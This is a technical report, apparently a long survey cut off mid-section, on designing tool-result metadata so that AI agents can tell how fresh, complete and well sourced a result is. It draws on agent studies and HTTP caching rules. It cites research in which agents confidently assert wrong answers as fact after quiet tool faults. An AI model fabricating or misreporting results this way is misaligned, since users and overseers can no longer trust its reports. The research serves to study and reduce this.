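# Designing tool interfaces that show AI agents how fresh, complete and well-sourced a result is

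## Tool results and the faults they hide

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next. The tool can be almost any software, such as a database query, a web search or a company's order system. Most of what the agent learns about the outside world while it works comes from tool results, so the quality of its decisions depends on them. A result can be old, cut short, empty for the wrong reason or drawn from a weak source and still look exactly like a good one. Engineers had this problem with web caches and databases long before language models existed, and they often dealt with it by sending information about the data along with the data, such as a timestamp, a row count or a checksum. Designers of tools for agents can do the same. How much this helps depends on whether anything in the system detects the fault and whether the agent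 behaves differently when warned.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, describes the tool-use loop. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a schema describing each tool's inputs. The model cannot run tools itself, so it emits a structured request that names a tool and supplies arguments, then stops. The program runs the operation, wraps the output in a result block, adds the block to the end of the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model reads the result and either requests another call or writes its answer. It never sees the tool's code, only the schema and the result.

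The harness is the program around the model. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, treat an agent as a model plus a harness. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness's work includes controlling what the model sees and how observations come back to it. Information can therefore be lost in the harness as well as in the tool. For example, the harness may shorten a long output before the model reads it.

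*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) walks through a simple exchange in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The model asks for a shell command that prints a file. The harness runs the command, appends an item with the call's identifier and the output text to the prompt, and queries the model again. Every later request repeats this history, so a wrong value that enters at step two is still in the prompt at step twenty, unless the harness has replaced the history with a summary. The summary may well keep the wrong value too.

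A tool result's envelope is the outer structure that holds its data and any information about that data. This information, such as an age, a count or a source, is called result metadata. Most envelopes have little room for it by default. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lists three fields for an ordinary tool result: the identifier of the call, the content, and an optional flag, `is_error`, for a call that failed. In its example, a weather tool returns "15 degrees". If the weather service is down, the developer can send the error message with the flag set to true, and the model can tell the user that the weather is unavailable. A tool author who wants to report that the 15 degrees dates from yesterday has to put that in the content.

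### A stock query

Suppose a supplier of machine parts uses an agent to answer its customers. A customer asks for 120 units of a part by Friday. Before it promises anything, the agent asks a stock tool how many units are available, and the tool returns:

```json
{"available": 142}
```

Since 142 is more than 120, the agent promises delivery. The tool's reply is valid and may be correct, but there is a lot the agent cannot tell from it.

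The agent cannot tell when the stock was last counted. The figure may be a minute old, or it may come from a batch job that ran last night, before three other customers placed orders. The agent also cannot tell whether every warehouse responded. If the tool adds up the stock of several sites and one of them timed out, 142 is too low. That does not affect this order, but it would lead the agent to turn away a customer who wanted 200. The number may also come from a fallback. Programmers often have a tool return the last stored value when a live lookup fails, so that a web page keeps working, but this hides the failure from an agent. Finally, the agent cannot tell which system supplied the figure. The figure in a warehouse system and the sales website's copy of it can differ, and only one of them may count units that another customer has already reserved.

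In all of these cases, the tool returns the same field with the same kind of number in it. A more capable model would have the same problem, because the missing facts are not in its input. At best, it could infer that something might be missing and search elsewhere.

A result that is wrong, old or partial, and that arrives in the normal format with no sign of error, is a silent fault. Researchers also write of silent errors, silent failures and quiet failures, with slightly different borders. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, a benchmark of e-commerce tasks, give a formal version that shows why such a fault spreads. Write $q$ for the user's query, $h_t$ for the history at step $t$ and $\mathcal{T}$ for the set of tools. The agent $A$ picks an action, $a_t = A(q, h_t, \mathcal{T})$. The environment $E$ then returns an observation, $o_t = E(a_t)$, and the loop appends the pair to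 everything that the agent will read at the next step:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

A silent error is an observation that differs from the correct one in a way that matters to the task, yet is plausible, fits the schema and carries no failure signal. The update rule handles it like a correct observation, so every later action depends on it. Zhang and colleagues listed seven types of silent error and built test cases for six. They left out stale values, reasoning that an agent can recognise staleness only from evidence about time, which it does not have. The stock agent also lacks this evidence.

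Such faults are easy to find in working tools. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) examined 15 biological databases and resources that agents reach through ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools. They confirmed 91 silent failures by hand across 198 test cases. These figures don't measure how often tools fail in general, because the tests targeted weaknesses that a model had already identified from documentation and code. Missing data or fields were the most common type of failure. The programming interface of the underlying resource caused 52 of the failures, and the wrapper, the layer of code that adapts that interface for agents, caused 25. Comparatively few began with the agent misreading a good result.

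### Loud and quiet failures

Researchers have tested whether a fault's visibility matters to agents. In *Tools Fail*, an early study, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave models tools such as a deliberately broken calculator and found that the models often accepted wrong outputs that came without an error signal. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) studied the question in longer tasks and compared the results with a baseline.

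Kraishan used 24 multi-step tasks from a public function-calling benchmark, in settings such as a file system, a trading interface and travel booking, and added a layer between the agent and its tools that could inject one fault per trial. Three kinds of fault were loud, meaning the agent received an error message: a timeout, a missing tool, and a parameter that the tool no longer accepted. In the quiet kind, the call succeeded and the returned value had the right type and shape, but its content was wrong. For instance, a number was changed by 20 to 60 percent, so a stock tool might return 200 instead of 142. Six models ran 1,920 trials in all. A separate model, which wasn't told whether there had been a fault, then read the call, the result and what the agent wrote next, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

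| Condition | Trials | Agent treated the result as a problem | Margin over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% | 64.5 points |
| Well-formed wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 32.0 points |
| No fault, call succeeded | 306 | 26.8% | baseline |

The last row is the baseline for the other two. An agent that complained about every result would score 100% on both kinds of fault without detecting anything, so only the margin over the baseline is evidence that agents react to the fault itself. By that measure, explicit errors have twice the effect of wrong values, while the ratio of the raw percentages is about 1.5. If baseline complaints are equally likely on faulty and sound results, agents would detect about 88% of explicit errors and 44% of wrong values. The study does not test that assumption. With 24 tasks the intervals are wide (46% to 71% for the raw rate on wrong values),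 but the order of the three conditions is not in doubt.

The three loud faults call for different responses, but their detection rates are within one percentage point of each other. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error channel than to the content of what a tool returns. Adding a line to the prompt that asked the agent to check the result of every call did not improve detection of quiet faults, which was 60.6% without the line and 59.6% with it. That test covered only two variants of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The scoring also counts a fault as missed if the agent noticed it but wrote nothing about it.

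None of Kraishan's six models was at the frontier by the time the paper appeared, but stronger models have the same problem. In RITE, a silent error in a value cut the task success of ten recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to between 35% and 53% of what it was when that value was correct. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, injected nine types of fault into tasks with files, databases and web requests. Depending on the model, 6% to 26% of runs ended with the agent asserting a wrong answer as fact.

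The studies differ on whether deliberation helps agents handle bad data. Kraishan found that reasoning models, which deliberate at length before they answer, noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. Kaynar and colleagues found that removing an agent's step-by-step reasoning raised fabrication from 17.3% to 25.6%. Both results can be true, because the first study compares different models and scores what they write after a fault, while the second changes the instructions to the same models and scores the final answer. Neither result supports a general rule that more deliberation makes an agent safer or less safe.

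Kraishan also compared the final state of the environment, such as files and bookings, across runs. Trials with a quiet fault ended in the same state as a clean run 60.4% of the time, while two clean runs of the same task agreed 63.3% of the time. The faults therefore seem to have had little effect on the final state. But this comparison misses wrong values that the agent only reads and passes on, as in the promise to the customer.

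### Detecting, stating and acting

For a fault to lead to a better decision, a system must detect it, state it in the result, and get the agent to act on that statement. A system can do one of these well and still fail at the others.

A fault is easiest to detect where it arises. In the stock tool, the line of code that returns a stored value runs only after a live lookup has failed, so the program can easily record the substitution at that point. Later steps receive only the number 142. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes a detector that checks tool responses against contracts, and tests it on faults that its authors transcribed from real production incidents. The detector caught 25 of 30 violations that the contracts could express over structured values, but only 6 of 27 corruptions inside plausible text. Kaynar and colleagues found a similar limit in a monitor that compared the agent's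 final answer with the tool outputs. It cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% on partial results, where a total computed from half the rows still agrees with the rows the agent received.

A tool can fail to report a fault even when the information is available. ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants, returns an attribute that marks which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification. Singh and colleagues found that the ToolUniverse wrapper dropped this attribute, so an agent could not tell which submissions counted. The fix is to pass the attribute through; better fault detection would not help. A stock tool has the same problem if it writes "warehouse 3 timed out" only to a log file, which an operator may read later but the agent never sees.

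An agent has to notice a fault and then act on it. Kaynar and colleagues tried a prompt that told agents to report unavailable data and never to invent a value. It reduced fabrication when the tool returned an explicit error but not when it returned partial results (38% before, 40% after), presumably because the agents did not know that anything was missing. Even an agent that suspects a fault may not follow it up. Among the RITE runs in which the agent noticed the silent error, 66% succeeded when it called the affected tool again and 39% when it did not. Easier tasks or better models may explain part of that gap, since the researchers did not control which agents called again. When Zhang and colleagues added a step that made models question each tool result before using it, the models noticed more faults and called again more often, but their success rose only modestly. In some of the benchmark's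 runs, the agent obtained usable evidence but lost it before answering.

RITE is also easier for an agent than many real systems, because repeating the original call returns the correct value. A stock tool that reads from a cache would return 142 again. The agent would then have to query a different system, make the promise conditional or pass the order to a person. It could not tell which of these is right from a field that marks the count as old.

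## How the design of tool output affects agents

Whether to mark a count as old is one of many choices in designing a tool's output. The designer also chooses how much to return, how to lay it out, and what to print when a command fails or has nothing to report. Researchers have studied these choices most closely in coding agents, where success is easy to measure by running tests the agent has not seen on the program it changed. In some of these experiments, the same model solved noticeably more tasks when its tools displayed results differently. But the experiments seldom vary just one piece of information at a time, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of fields such as a result's age or source.

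### The agent-computer interface

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea of an agent-computer interface, which consists of the commands an agent can use and the format of the computer's responses. The paper compares this to the graphical interfaces that people use. Programmers usually edit code in an editor that underlines syntax errors and shows their position in the file, rather than with bare shell commands, and a language model may benefit from the same information as text. Irrelevant lines are a bigger problem for a model than for a person, who can skim past them. Every line a model reads takes up space in its context, the limited amount of text it can process at once, and may distract it. Yang and colleagues therefore designed the commands and responses for a model, without changing the model itself.

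Their system, SWE-agent, fixes bugs in Python projects. It keeps the Linux shell and adds commands for viewing, searching and editing files. The file viewer shows at most 100 lines at a time. For lines 201 to 300 of an imaginary 620-line file, its output would look like this:

```
[File: orders.py (620 lines total)]
(200 lines above)
201:def reserve(part, quantity):
202:    stock = lookup(part)
...
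300:    return order
(320 lines below)
```

If the agent doesn't find the function it needs in this window, it can see that 520 lines remain. The shell commands `head` and `sed` can also print a range of lines, but their output doesn't show how many lines are outside that range. The line numbers also save the model some arithmetic, because it can copy them into its next command.

SWE-agent's search commands print the number of matches first and a line marking the end of the matches last. When a query has more than 50 matches, the agent gets none of them, only a suggestion to write a more specific query. This requires another call to the model, which Yang and colleagues accepted to keep results short. Many shell commands print nothing when they succeed. In that case, SWE-agent returns a message that the command ran successfully and produced no output, so the agent does not have to interpret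 an empty reply.

To edit a file, the agent gives a range of line numbers and the new text. SWE-agent makes the change and runs a syntax checker. If the checker finds no error, the viewer shows the new version of the file. Otherwise, SWE-agent undoes the edit and returns the error, the code as the edit would have left it, and the original code. During development, Yang and colleagues tried leaving out parts of this message. Without the error, agents could misdiagnose their mistake. They repeated the same command more often when the rejected code was missing. Without the original code, they sometimes based the next edit on the rejected code, which was more recent in the conversation. This is close to a test of individual fields in a tool result, but Yang and colleagues give no figures for it.

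### Which ablations test visibility

An ablation removes or changes one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. Yang and colleagues ran their ablations with GPT-4 Turbo on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports from open-source Python projects. The full system solved 54 of the 300. By default, its harness collapses all but the last five tool outputs to a single line each, and its prompt includes an example of a solved task. Two of the ablations change these defaults.

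| Change to the interface | Solve rate | What the change tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.0% | |
| Edit command without the syntax check | 15.0% | Error message and blocking of bad edits |
| No edit command, only shell editing | 10.3% | Ease of editing and display of the result |
| Search matches shown one at a time | 12.0% | Layout of search results |
| No search commands | 15.7% | Access to the search tool |
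| 30-line file window | 14.3% | Amount of text |
| Whole file shown | 12.7% | Amount of text |
| All earlier outputs kept in full | 15.0% | Removal of old text |
| No worked example | 16.3% | Instructions |

Only the two editing ablations change whether the agent can see the effect of its actions, and each also changes something else. Removing the syntax check removes the error message, but it also lets bad edits stay in the file. Removing the edit command leaves the agent with shell tools that change files silently, but those tools also make it hard to change several lines at once. Even with the error message, agents often failed to recover from a bad edit. Their chance of eventually getting an edit right was 90.5% before the first attempt and 57.2% after one failure, though this drop may partly reflect that harder edits are more likely to fail in the first place.

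In the ablation of the search layout, agents that saw matches one at a time could reach all of them, but they tended to go through every match until they had used up their budget. They solved fewer tasks than agents with no search commands.

The solve rate was 5.3 points lower when the viewer showed the whole file than when it showed a 100-line window. So a tool may help an agent by returning less, but the agent then needs to know that there is more. However, Yang and colleagues did not test the viewer without its line counts, so it is unknown how much the counts contribute. The best window size may also depend on the model. In a trial on 37 development tasks, a 200-line window lowered GPT-4 Turbo's solve rate from 15.1% to 10.8%, but lowered Claude 3 Opus's only from 8.1% to 7.1%.

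The history ablation comes closest to a test of freshness. An old view of a file may show code that the agent has since changed, so collapsing it removes stale information. Collapsing it also shortens the prompt, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Yang and colleagues do not report testing a harness that keeps the old view and labels it as out of date.

Six runs of the full system scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain gaps of three points or more, though three points is only nine tasks. Yang and colleagues lead with a gain of 10.7 points over an agent with only a shell. That comparison is somewhat generous, because SWE-agent had the worked example (18.0%) and the shell agent did not (7.3%). The gap is 7.0 points if both agents have the example and 9.0 if neither does.

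### What later coding agents kept

These solve rates are out of date. The SWE-agent team has since released mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is bash, a standard Linux shell, according to its page on PyPI, the Python package index. The SWE-bench team uses it for a leaderboard that compares models without special tools. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) cites a score above 74% for mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of the benchmark that people have checked, and calls the conclusion of the SWE-agent study partly stale. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite contain different tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable, but recent models can fix most such bugs without special commands.

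Other coding agents kept more of the design. In *The Devil Is in the Interface*, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026) list Claude Code, OpenHands and TRAE among the agents with structured tools for common operations such as searching, viewing part of a file and editing. To test these tools, they gave agents six toolsets with similar capabilities and ran three models ten times on each of 65 bug reports. Solve rates were broadly similar across the toolsets, but agents with the structured tools were more consistent than agents with a plain shell. The estimated chance of solving a task nine times out of nine rose from 2.0% to 9.4% for the weakest model, Qwen3Coder-30B, and from 25.2% to 28.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Xu and colleagues think the structured tools helped by preventing malformed commands and broken edits, which weaker models produce more often.

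Yang, Yu and Desell compared three tool setups in two commercial agents, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Codex running GPT-5.5. Each agent worked with its normal tools, a set built around the shell, or a single tool that runs code. Pass rates differed by less than three percentage points. Costs differed more. Depending on the agent and the type of task, the code tool ranged from 24.6% cheaper to 14.4% more expensive than the cheapest alternative. Only two of the four cost differences were statistically significant.

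The code tool also shortened the longest results Codex received when it fixed bugs. With its normal tools, the 99th-percentile result reached a ceiling of about 40,000 characters. With the code tool, it was about 17,000, because the agent wrote programs that narrowed the query or printed only part of the answer. A capable model may therefore need less help with long output, but partial output doesn't show how much was left out unless the agent's program prints a count.

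These results may not carry over to agents without a shell. A coding agent can find most of the information a plain interface leaves out, for example by running a command that counts the lines in a file, but the stock agent has no way to look up the date of the last stock count.

### Anthropic's guidance on writing tools

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents*, published in September 2025, applies similar ideas to tools in general, such as those for messages, calendars and customer records. Most of the advice came from repeatedly improving Anthropic's internal tools with Claude's help.

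Anthropic recommends readable identifiers in place of opaque ones. For example, a stock tool could call a warehouse "Leeds" instead of using a random string of letters and digits. Anthropic reports that replacing random identifiers with meaningful names, or even with simple numbers counted from zero, significantly improved Claude's precision in retrieval tasks by reducing hallucinations. It appears to have measured this effect, but it gives no figures.

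A tool can also let the agent choose between a concise and a detailed response. In Anthropic's example, from the messaging service Slack, the concise response contains only the content of a message thread and takes 72 tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. The detailed response takes 206 tokens and adds the thread, channel and user identifiers that the agent needs for further calls, such as fetching replies. Anthropic does not report how the choice of format affects accuracy.

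A designer who follows this advice could easily leave needed metadata out of the concise response. Suppose the stock tool returns only the number 142 in its concise response and adds the time of the count in its detailed one. An agent that sees only the number has no reason to doubt it, and so no reason to request the detailed response. The time of the count and any warehouse that failed to respond therefore belong in the concise response.

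For results that could be long, Anthropic recommends pagination, filtering or truncation, with sensible default limits. Claude Code limits tool responses to 25,000 tokens by default. If a tool truncates a response, it should suggest a better approach, such as several narrow searches instead of a broad one. Error messages should likewise explain what to correct, perhaps with an example of valid input, rather than just give a code. This advice is based on experience, and Anthropic reports no tests comparing the 25,000-token limit with other limits or comparing different error messages.

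Anthropic compared human-written toolsets for Slack and the project-management service Asana with versions that Claude had optimised, using tasks that the developers had set aside while improving the tools. The optimised versions led to higher accuracy, but a comparison of whole toolsets cannot show which change was responsible. Anthropic also credits refined tool descriptions for a leading score by Claude Sonnet 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Agents read tool descriptions before they call a tool, so this score is not evidence about the content of tool results.

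### Differences between models and the limits of the evidence

Anthropic found that no single format, such as JSON, XML or Markdown, suits every task and agent, and it advises developers to run their own tests. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) includes one such test, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 33 tasks when Markdown was used for free text and XML tags for actions and tool outputs, compared with 27 when only XML was used. MiMo-V2.5-Base solved 42 with the mixed format and 38 with XML alone. The format also applied to the model's own reasoning and commands, so the test does not isolate the effect of tool output.

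Wording that helps in one system can hurt in another. SWE-agent's message for a successful command with no output seems harmless, but *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) reports that a similar message from a Python tool was ambiguous and degraded performance, possibly because a program can compute a total, fail to print it and still run successfully. *DOCSCHISEL* (2026) reports a related problem with tool documentation, where 12 of 17 types of information changed the success rate in different directions for GPT-4o, GLM-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. If result metadata behaves in the same way, a field that helps one model may do nothing for another, or even make it perform worse.

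All this is good evidence that the form of a tool's output can change an agent's success, consistency and cost, but none of it isolates the effect of a field that shows a result's age, completeness or source. To test that, a researcher would have to give agents the same data through the same tool, with and without the field. In the stock example, some agents would receive only the number 142, while others would also receive the time of the count, set to a minute ago in half the trials and yesterday in the rest. If the agents became equally cautious in both halves, they would be reacting to the presence of a timestamp rather than the age of the data.

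## How a result states its age and how long it stays valid

A tool needs a time to measure from to mark a count as old. Many tool results contain a field called `timestamp`, but that name can refer to at least four different times, which can be many hours apart.

### Four times behind one field

Suppose a worker at the parts supplier finishes counting a shelf at 18:00 on Monday, and a batch job writes the count to the stock database at 23:30. On Tuesday morning the agent calls the stock tool, which reads the database at 09:14:00. The result reaches the agent two seconds later.

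| Meaning of "timestamp" | Stock example | What knows this time |
|---|---|---|
| When the fact held in the world | Monday 18:00 | The worker or scanner at the shelf |
| When the source recorded it | Monday 23:30 | The database |
| When the tool fetched it | Tuesday 09:14:00 | The tool |
| When the agent received it | Tuesday 09:14:02 | The harness |

The fetch time is the easiest for a programmer to supply, because it takes a single call to the system clock. The tool then returns:

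```json
{"available": 142, "timestamp": "2026-10-06T09:14:00Z"}
```

The count is more than 15 hours old. The timestamp is correct, but an agent that checks it will conclude that the count is two seconds old. If customers ordered 60 units overnight, 82 are left, and the agent will still promise 120. The timestamp may do more harm than having none, because it gives the agent a reason to trust the count.

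Separate field names such as `counted_at`, `recorded_at` and `fetched_at` make clear which event each timestamp refers to. The tool can't supply the time of receipt, so the harness has to add it. That time is usually close to the fetch time, but the gap can grow, for example when the harness answers a repeated call from its own store of earlier results.

A value with an old recording time may still be correct. If the database updates a part's record whenever someone orders that part, a record that last changed three weeks ago may belong to a part that nobody has ordered since. The age of data is the time since it was last known to match its source, which can be a few seconds even when the value has not changed for weeks.

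### How HTTP calculates age

HTTP, the protocol behind the web and most programming interfaces, has the most fully developed model of age. A web cache stores copies of responses so that it can answer later requests without contacting the origin server, which produced them. *HTTP Caching* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, RFC 9111, 2022), the current standard, defines how a cache decides whether a copy is still usable, based on a few header fields sent with the response but outside its body.

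| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| `Date` | When the origin server generated the response |
| `Last-Modified` | When the origin server believes the content last changed |
| `Age` | Estimated seconds since the origin server generated or confirmed the response |
| `Cache-Control: max-age` | How many seconds the response counts as fresh |
| `ETag` | A label for this version of the content |

A response is fresh while its age is less than its freshness lifetime, and stale after that. The lifetime usually comes from `max-age`. If that is missing, the cache can use `Expires`, an older field that gives an expiry date. If the server supplied neither, the cache may estimate the lifetime, typically as 10% of the time since the content last changed. A page that last changed ten days ago would then count as fresh for one day. Even an explicit lifetime is a prediction that the content probably won't change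 sooner.

The age takes more work, because a response may have passed through several caches. Each one reports its estimate in the `Age` field, and the recipient continues the count from there. Suppose the stock tool requests a figure over HTTP. The response arrives 2 seconds later with an `Age` of 240 and a `max-age` of 300, and the agent uses the figure 70 seconds after that. The recipient first adds the response delay to the reported age:

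$$\text{response delay} = \text{response time} - \text{request time} = 2$$

$$\text{corrected age} = \text{Age} + \text{response delay} = 240 + 2 = 242$$

The cache that answered worked out the 240 at some point during those 2 seconds. Counting the whole delay may overstate the age slightly but cannot understate it. Next comes the time that the response has spent with the recipient:

$$\text{resident time} = \text{now} - \text{response time} = 70$$

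$$\text{current age} = 242 + 70 = 312$$

Since 312 is more than 300, the figure is stale. It had 58 seconds left when it arrived.

A second way to estimate the age on arrival is to subtract `Date` from the recipient's clock and replace a negative result with zero. This works only if the recipient's clock agrees with the clock that set `Date`. When very old caches may have left out the `Age` field, the standard allows a recipient to use the larger of the two estimates. If the recipient's clock ran a minute fast, the second estimate would be about 300 seconds instead of 240, and a usable response could look stale on arrival.

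The age formula treats a missing `Age` field as zero, but Fielding and colleagues warn that its absence does not show that anyone contacted the origin server. A tool that copies the formula without handling this case would report an unknown age as "0 seconds old". Some software doesn't calculate age at all. Nakamura (2024), in *Cache*, proposed a patch to add the calculation to a web server's cache.

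A web cache adds the last 70 seconds because it recalculates a response's age each time it uses it. An agent's context also stores old responses, but nothing in it updates their ages, so a response that arrived with "Age: 240" still shows 240 an hour later. The standard does not cover this case, because its rules do not necessarily apply to what an application does with data after retrieving it.

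None of these fields gives the time of the stock count either. If the supplier's web server builds a new response at 09:14 from last night's table, `Date` will be 09:14 and the age will be zero. HTTP measures only the time since the response left the origin server, so the tool's author has to add the time between the count and that response.

### Checking a stored copy

A stale copy may still be correct, so a cache can check with the server whether the content has changed before downloading it again. This check is called validation in HTTP. In an example from the developer Kavanagh, a server sends a short article at 10:00:00 with a `max-age` of 60 and the `ETag` "article-v7". At 10:01:01 the copy is stale, so the cache repeats the request with the header `If-None-Match: "article-v7"`. The server still has version 7 and replies with status 304, "Not Modified", and no body. The cache updates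 the stored headers and can use the copy for another minute. `Last-Modified` is still 09:30:00, so the article has not changed for 31 minutes, but the cached copy's age is close to zero.

If the server has no version labels, the cache can send the modification date instead. Either way, a match shows only that the server's content hasn't changed. The stock system would return a 304 if its database record hadn't changed, even if someone had since taken parts off the shelf.

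A stock tool could offer the same check by returning a version label with each count and accepting that label in later calls. If the count hasn't changed, a useful reply would be "Still 142, confirmed at 09:20." The wrapper should not pass on a bare 304, because the model could mistake the missing body for an empty result.

### Stale data in place of an error

HTTP can let a cache send an old response instead of an error when the origin server fails. *HTTP Cache-Control Extensions for Stale Content* (Nottingham, 2010) describes a setting for this, `stale-if-error`. In its example, a response is fresh for 600 seconds, and the cache may use it for another 1,200 seconds if an error occurs. After 900 seconds, the cache tries to validate its copy, and the server returns status 500, an internal error, with the body "failure". The client instead receives status 200, which means success, and the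 old body, "success". The only sign of the problem is the header `Age: 900`. The cache passes the error on to the client only after 1,800 seconds.

Like the stock tool's fallback, this standard web feature hides the failure from an agent. The tool's author may not know about it, because the setting can be in a cache between the tool and the stock system.

A related setting, `stale-while-revalidate`, lets a cache send a stale copy immediately while it fetches a new one in the background. An agent that calls the tool again a few seconds later might then get a different number with no explanation.

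A server can use the `must-revalidate` setting to make a cache return an error, instead of a stale copy, when it cannot check that copy. Fielding and colleagues reserve the setting for cases where a failed check could cause incorrect operation, such as "a silently unexecuted financial transaction". A delivery promise based on an outdated stock count seems close enough to qualify.

### Why HTTP dropped its stale warning

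An earlier caching standard from the HTTP Working Group had an explicit label for stale responses, a `Warning` header with codes such as 110, "Response is Stale", and 111, "Revalidation Failed". Under draft rules that Nottingham (2011) quoted on the group's mailing list, a cache should send code 110 with every stale response. When someone in the same discussion claimed that nobody implemented the warnings, Moore replied that the cache in Apache HttpClient, a widely used Java library, did. But Nottingham (2019) wrote that the software between clients and servers did not use the header consistently, and the 2022 standard made it obsolete.

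Fielding and colleagues give two main reasons. Few programs generated the header or showed it to users, and a recipient could work out most of its information from other fields, such as `Age`.

Most agents cannot tell from HTTP headers that a result is stale. A browser can compare `Age` with `max-age`, but a tool wrapper typically extracts the data from the body and discards the headers, so the model receives neither value. The tool or the harness has to make the comparison and write the outcome into the text that the model reads.

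The first reason also matters for anyone designing result metadata. The header was useful only if the cache added it, every program on the way kept it and the client displayed it, and in practice most of them did not. A freshness field for agents likewise depends on several programs by different authors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol through which AI applications connect to tools, has its own caching fields, but they reach the model only if the harness passes them on.

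### An absolute time, an age or a label

A tool has at least three ways to state in the content that the stock count is old, and each can mislead the agent under different conditions.

| Form | What the model needs | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| `counted_at: 2026-10-05T18:00:00Z` | The present time and a subtraction | The model has the wrong present time or mixes up time zones |
| `age: 15 h 14 min` | Nothing further at first reading | The number stays the same while the conversation goes on |
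| `stale: true` | A threshold that suits the task | The label hides the actual age, and `stale: false` can stop being true |

An absolute time remains correct however long it stays in the context. But a language model has no clock, so it can't work out how old a result is unless its input includes the current time. Without that, it may default to a date near the end of its training data, and last night's count could then appear to come from the future. If the harness provides the date only at the start of a session, that date becomes wrong when the session runs for days. HTTP requires a cache without a clock to validate a stored response every time it uses it. An agent without the current time could likewise call the tool again before each decision, provided that the tool doesn't answer from a cache.

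A computed age avoids this problem when the result is new, because the tool has already done the subtraction. It suits an agent that reads a result and acts on it immediately. In a longer task, the harness would have to update the number or give the model enough information to update it itself.

A label leaves the model the least to work out, but someone has to choose the threshold, and one threshold rarely suits every decision. An hour-old count of 142 units is good enough for a customer who wants 5 but risky for one who wants 120. An HTTP client can set its own limits in a request, specifying the greatest age it will accept (`max-age`) or how much longer the response must stay fresh (`min-fresh`), although caches do not have to comply. A stock tool could accept similar arguments and return an error when it cannot meet the limits.

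Since these forms fail under different conditions, it makes sense to combine them:

```json
{
  "available": 142,
  "counted_at": "2026-10-05T18:00:00Z",
  "fetched_at": "2026-10-06T09:14:00Z",
  "age_when_fetched": "15 h 14 min",
  "freshness": "stale (counts are valid for 4 h)"
}
```

The model can treat the latest `fetched_at` in its context as a lower bound on the present time and use it to estimate how much older the earlier results have become. This report later covers experiments on whether models do this, such as TRAP and Temporally Blind, along with studies of pilots who see the age of data on their displays.

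### Refresh schedules and the age of data

A statement of age is useful only if the tool knows the age of the specific item it returns. The benchmark *ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, September 2026) shows that the age of a whole cache can be misleading. It simulates a company that manages software licences. The company's data is held in a warehouse database, a store of current records, a rate-limited web interface and a set of contracts, and a program simulates hirings, price changes and renewals day by day. A ledger records every change, so the benchmark can compute the right answer for any moment. An answer counts as a freshness error if it is wrong now but was right when the system last refreshed the data behind it.

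One model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, answered 180 questions from a cache built either 1 day or 28 days earlier. In half of the runs the system refreshed user records and licence assignments every day, prices every 7 days and contract terms every 30 days. In the other half it never refreshed anything. With the one-day cache, both settings produced the same 7 freshness errors. With the 28-day cache, there were 4 errors with scheduled refresh and 45 without. The errors came from these types of data:

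| Data (28-day cache) | Age with refresh | Errors with refresh | Age without refresh | Errors without refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User status | 1 day | 0 | 29 days | 15 |
| Licence assignments | 1 day | 0 | 29 days | 10 |
| Prices | 5 days | 4 | 29 days | 20 |
| Contract terms | 29 days | 0 | 29 days | 0 |

The paper's subtitle credits "Refresh Scheduling, Not Cache Age", but cache age there means how long the cache has existed. The time since each item's last refresh separates the two settings very well. A tool should therefore report when the data behind an answer was last refreshed, because a date for the whole cache could make day-old records look a month old.

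Age alone is not enough. The contract terms were 29 days old in both settings and caused no errors, because contracts seldom changed. Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick conclude that the risk depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the rate of change, and they advise setting intervals from measured rates. A tool could also give the model a rough rate, such as "this count usually changes several times a day".

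The system's count of how often data had outlived its permitted lifetime was also misleading in the benchmark. The count was zero with scheduled refresh because nothing expired, and zero without it because the program skipped the check. A tool that returns `stale: false` because no check ran would mislead an agent in the same way, so `stale` needs a third value for "not checked".

The contrast between 4 and 45 errors is large, but the benchmark covers only one model, one agent framework and synthetic data. The error counts are too small to support many other conclusions. In another comparison with refresh on, caches of 1, 14 and 28 days led to 7, 4 and 4 errors, but the paper is inconsistent about which of these runs used the model's reasoning mode. Of the 180 questions, 109 concerned quantities missing from the system's data catalogue, which accounts for most of its other mistakes. The experiment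 also didn't show the model how old the data was, so it measures how often stale data leads to wrong answers but doesn't test whether a warning would have prevented them.

### Fresh when read, stale when acted on

Even a perfectly fresh result gets older between the decision and the action. Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat (2026), in *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action*, give this a simple mathematical form. They distinguish six times: when someone writes the evidence, when someone last verifies it, when the model decides, the last moment at which it can revise the decision, when the action happens, and when the outcome becomes known. The age of the evidence at the time of action is the sum of two gaps:

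$$t_{\text{act}} - t_{\text{verify}} = (t_{\text{decide}} - t_{\text{verify}}) + (t_{\text{act}} - t_{\text{decide}})$$

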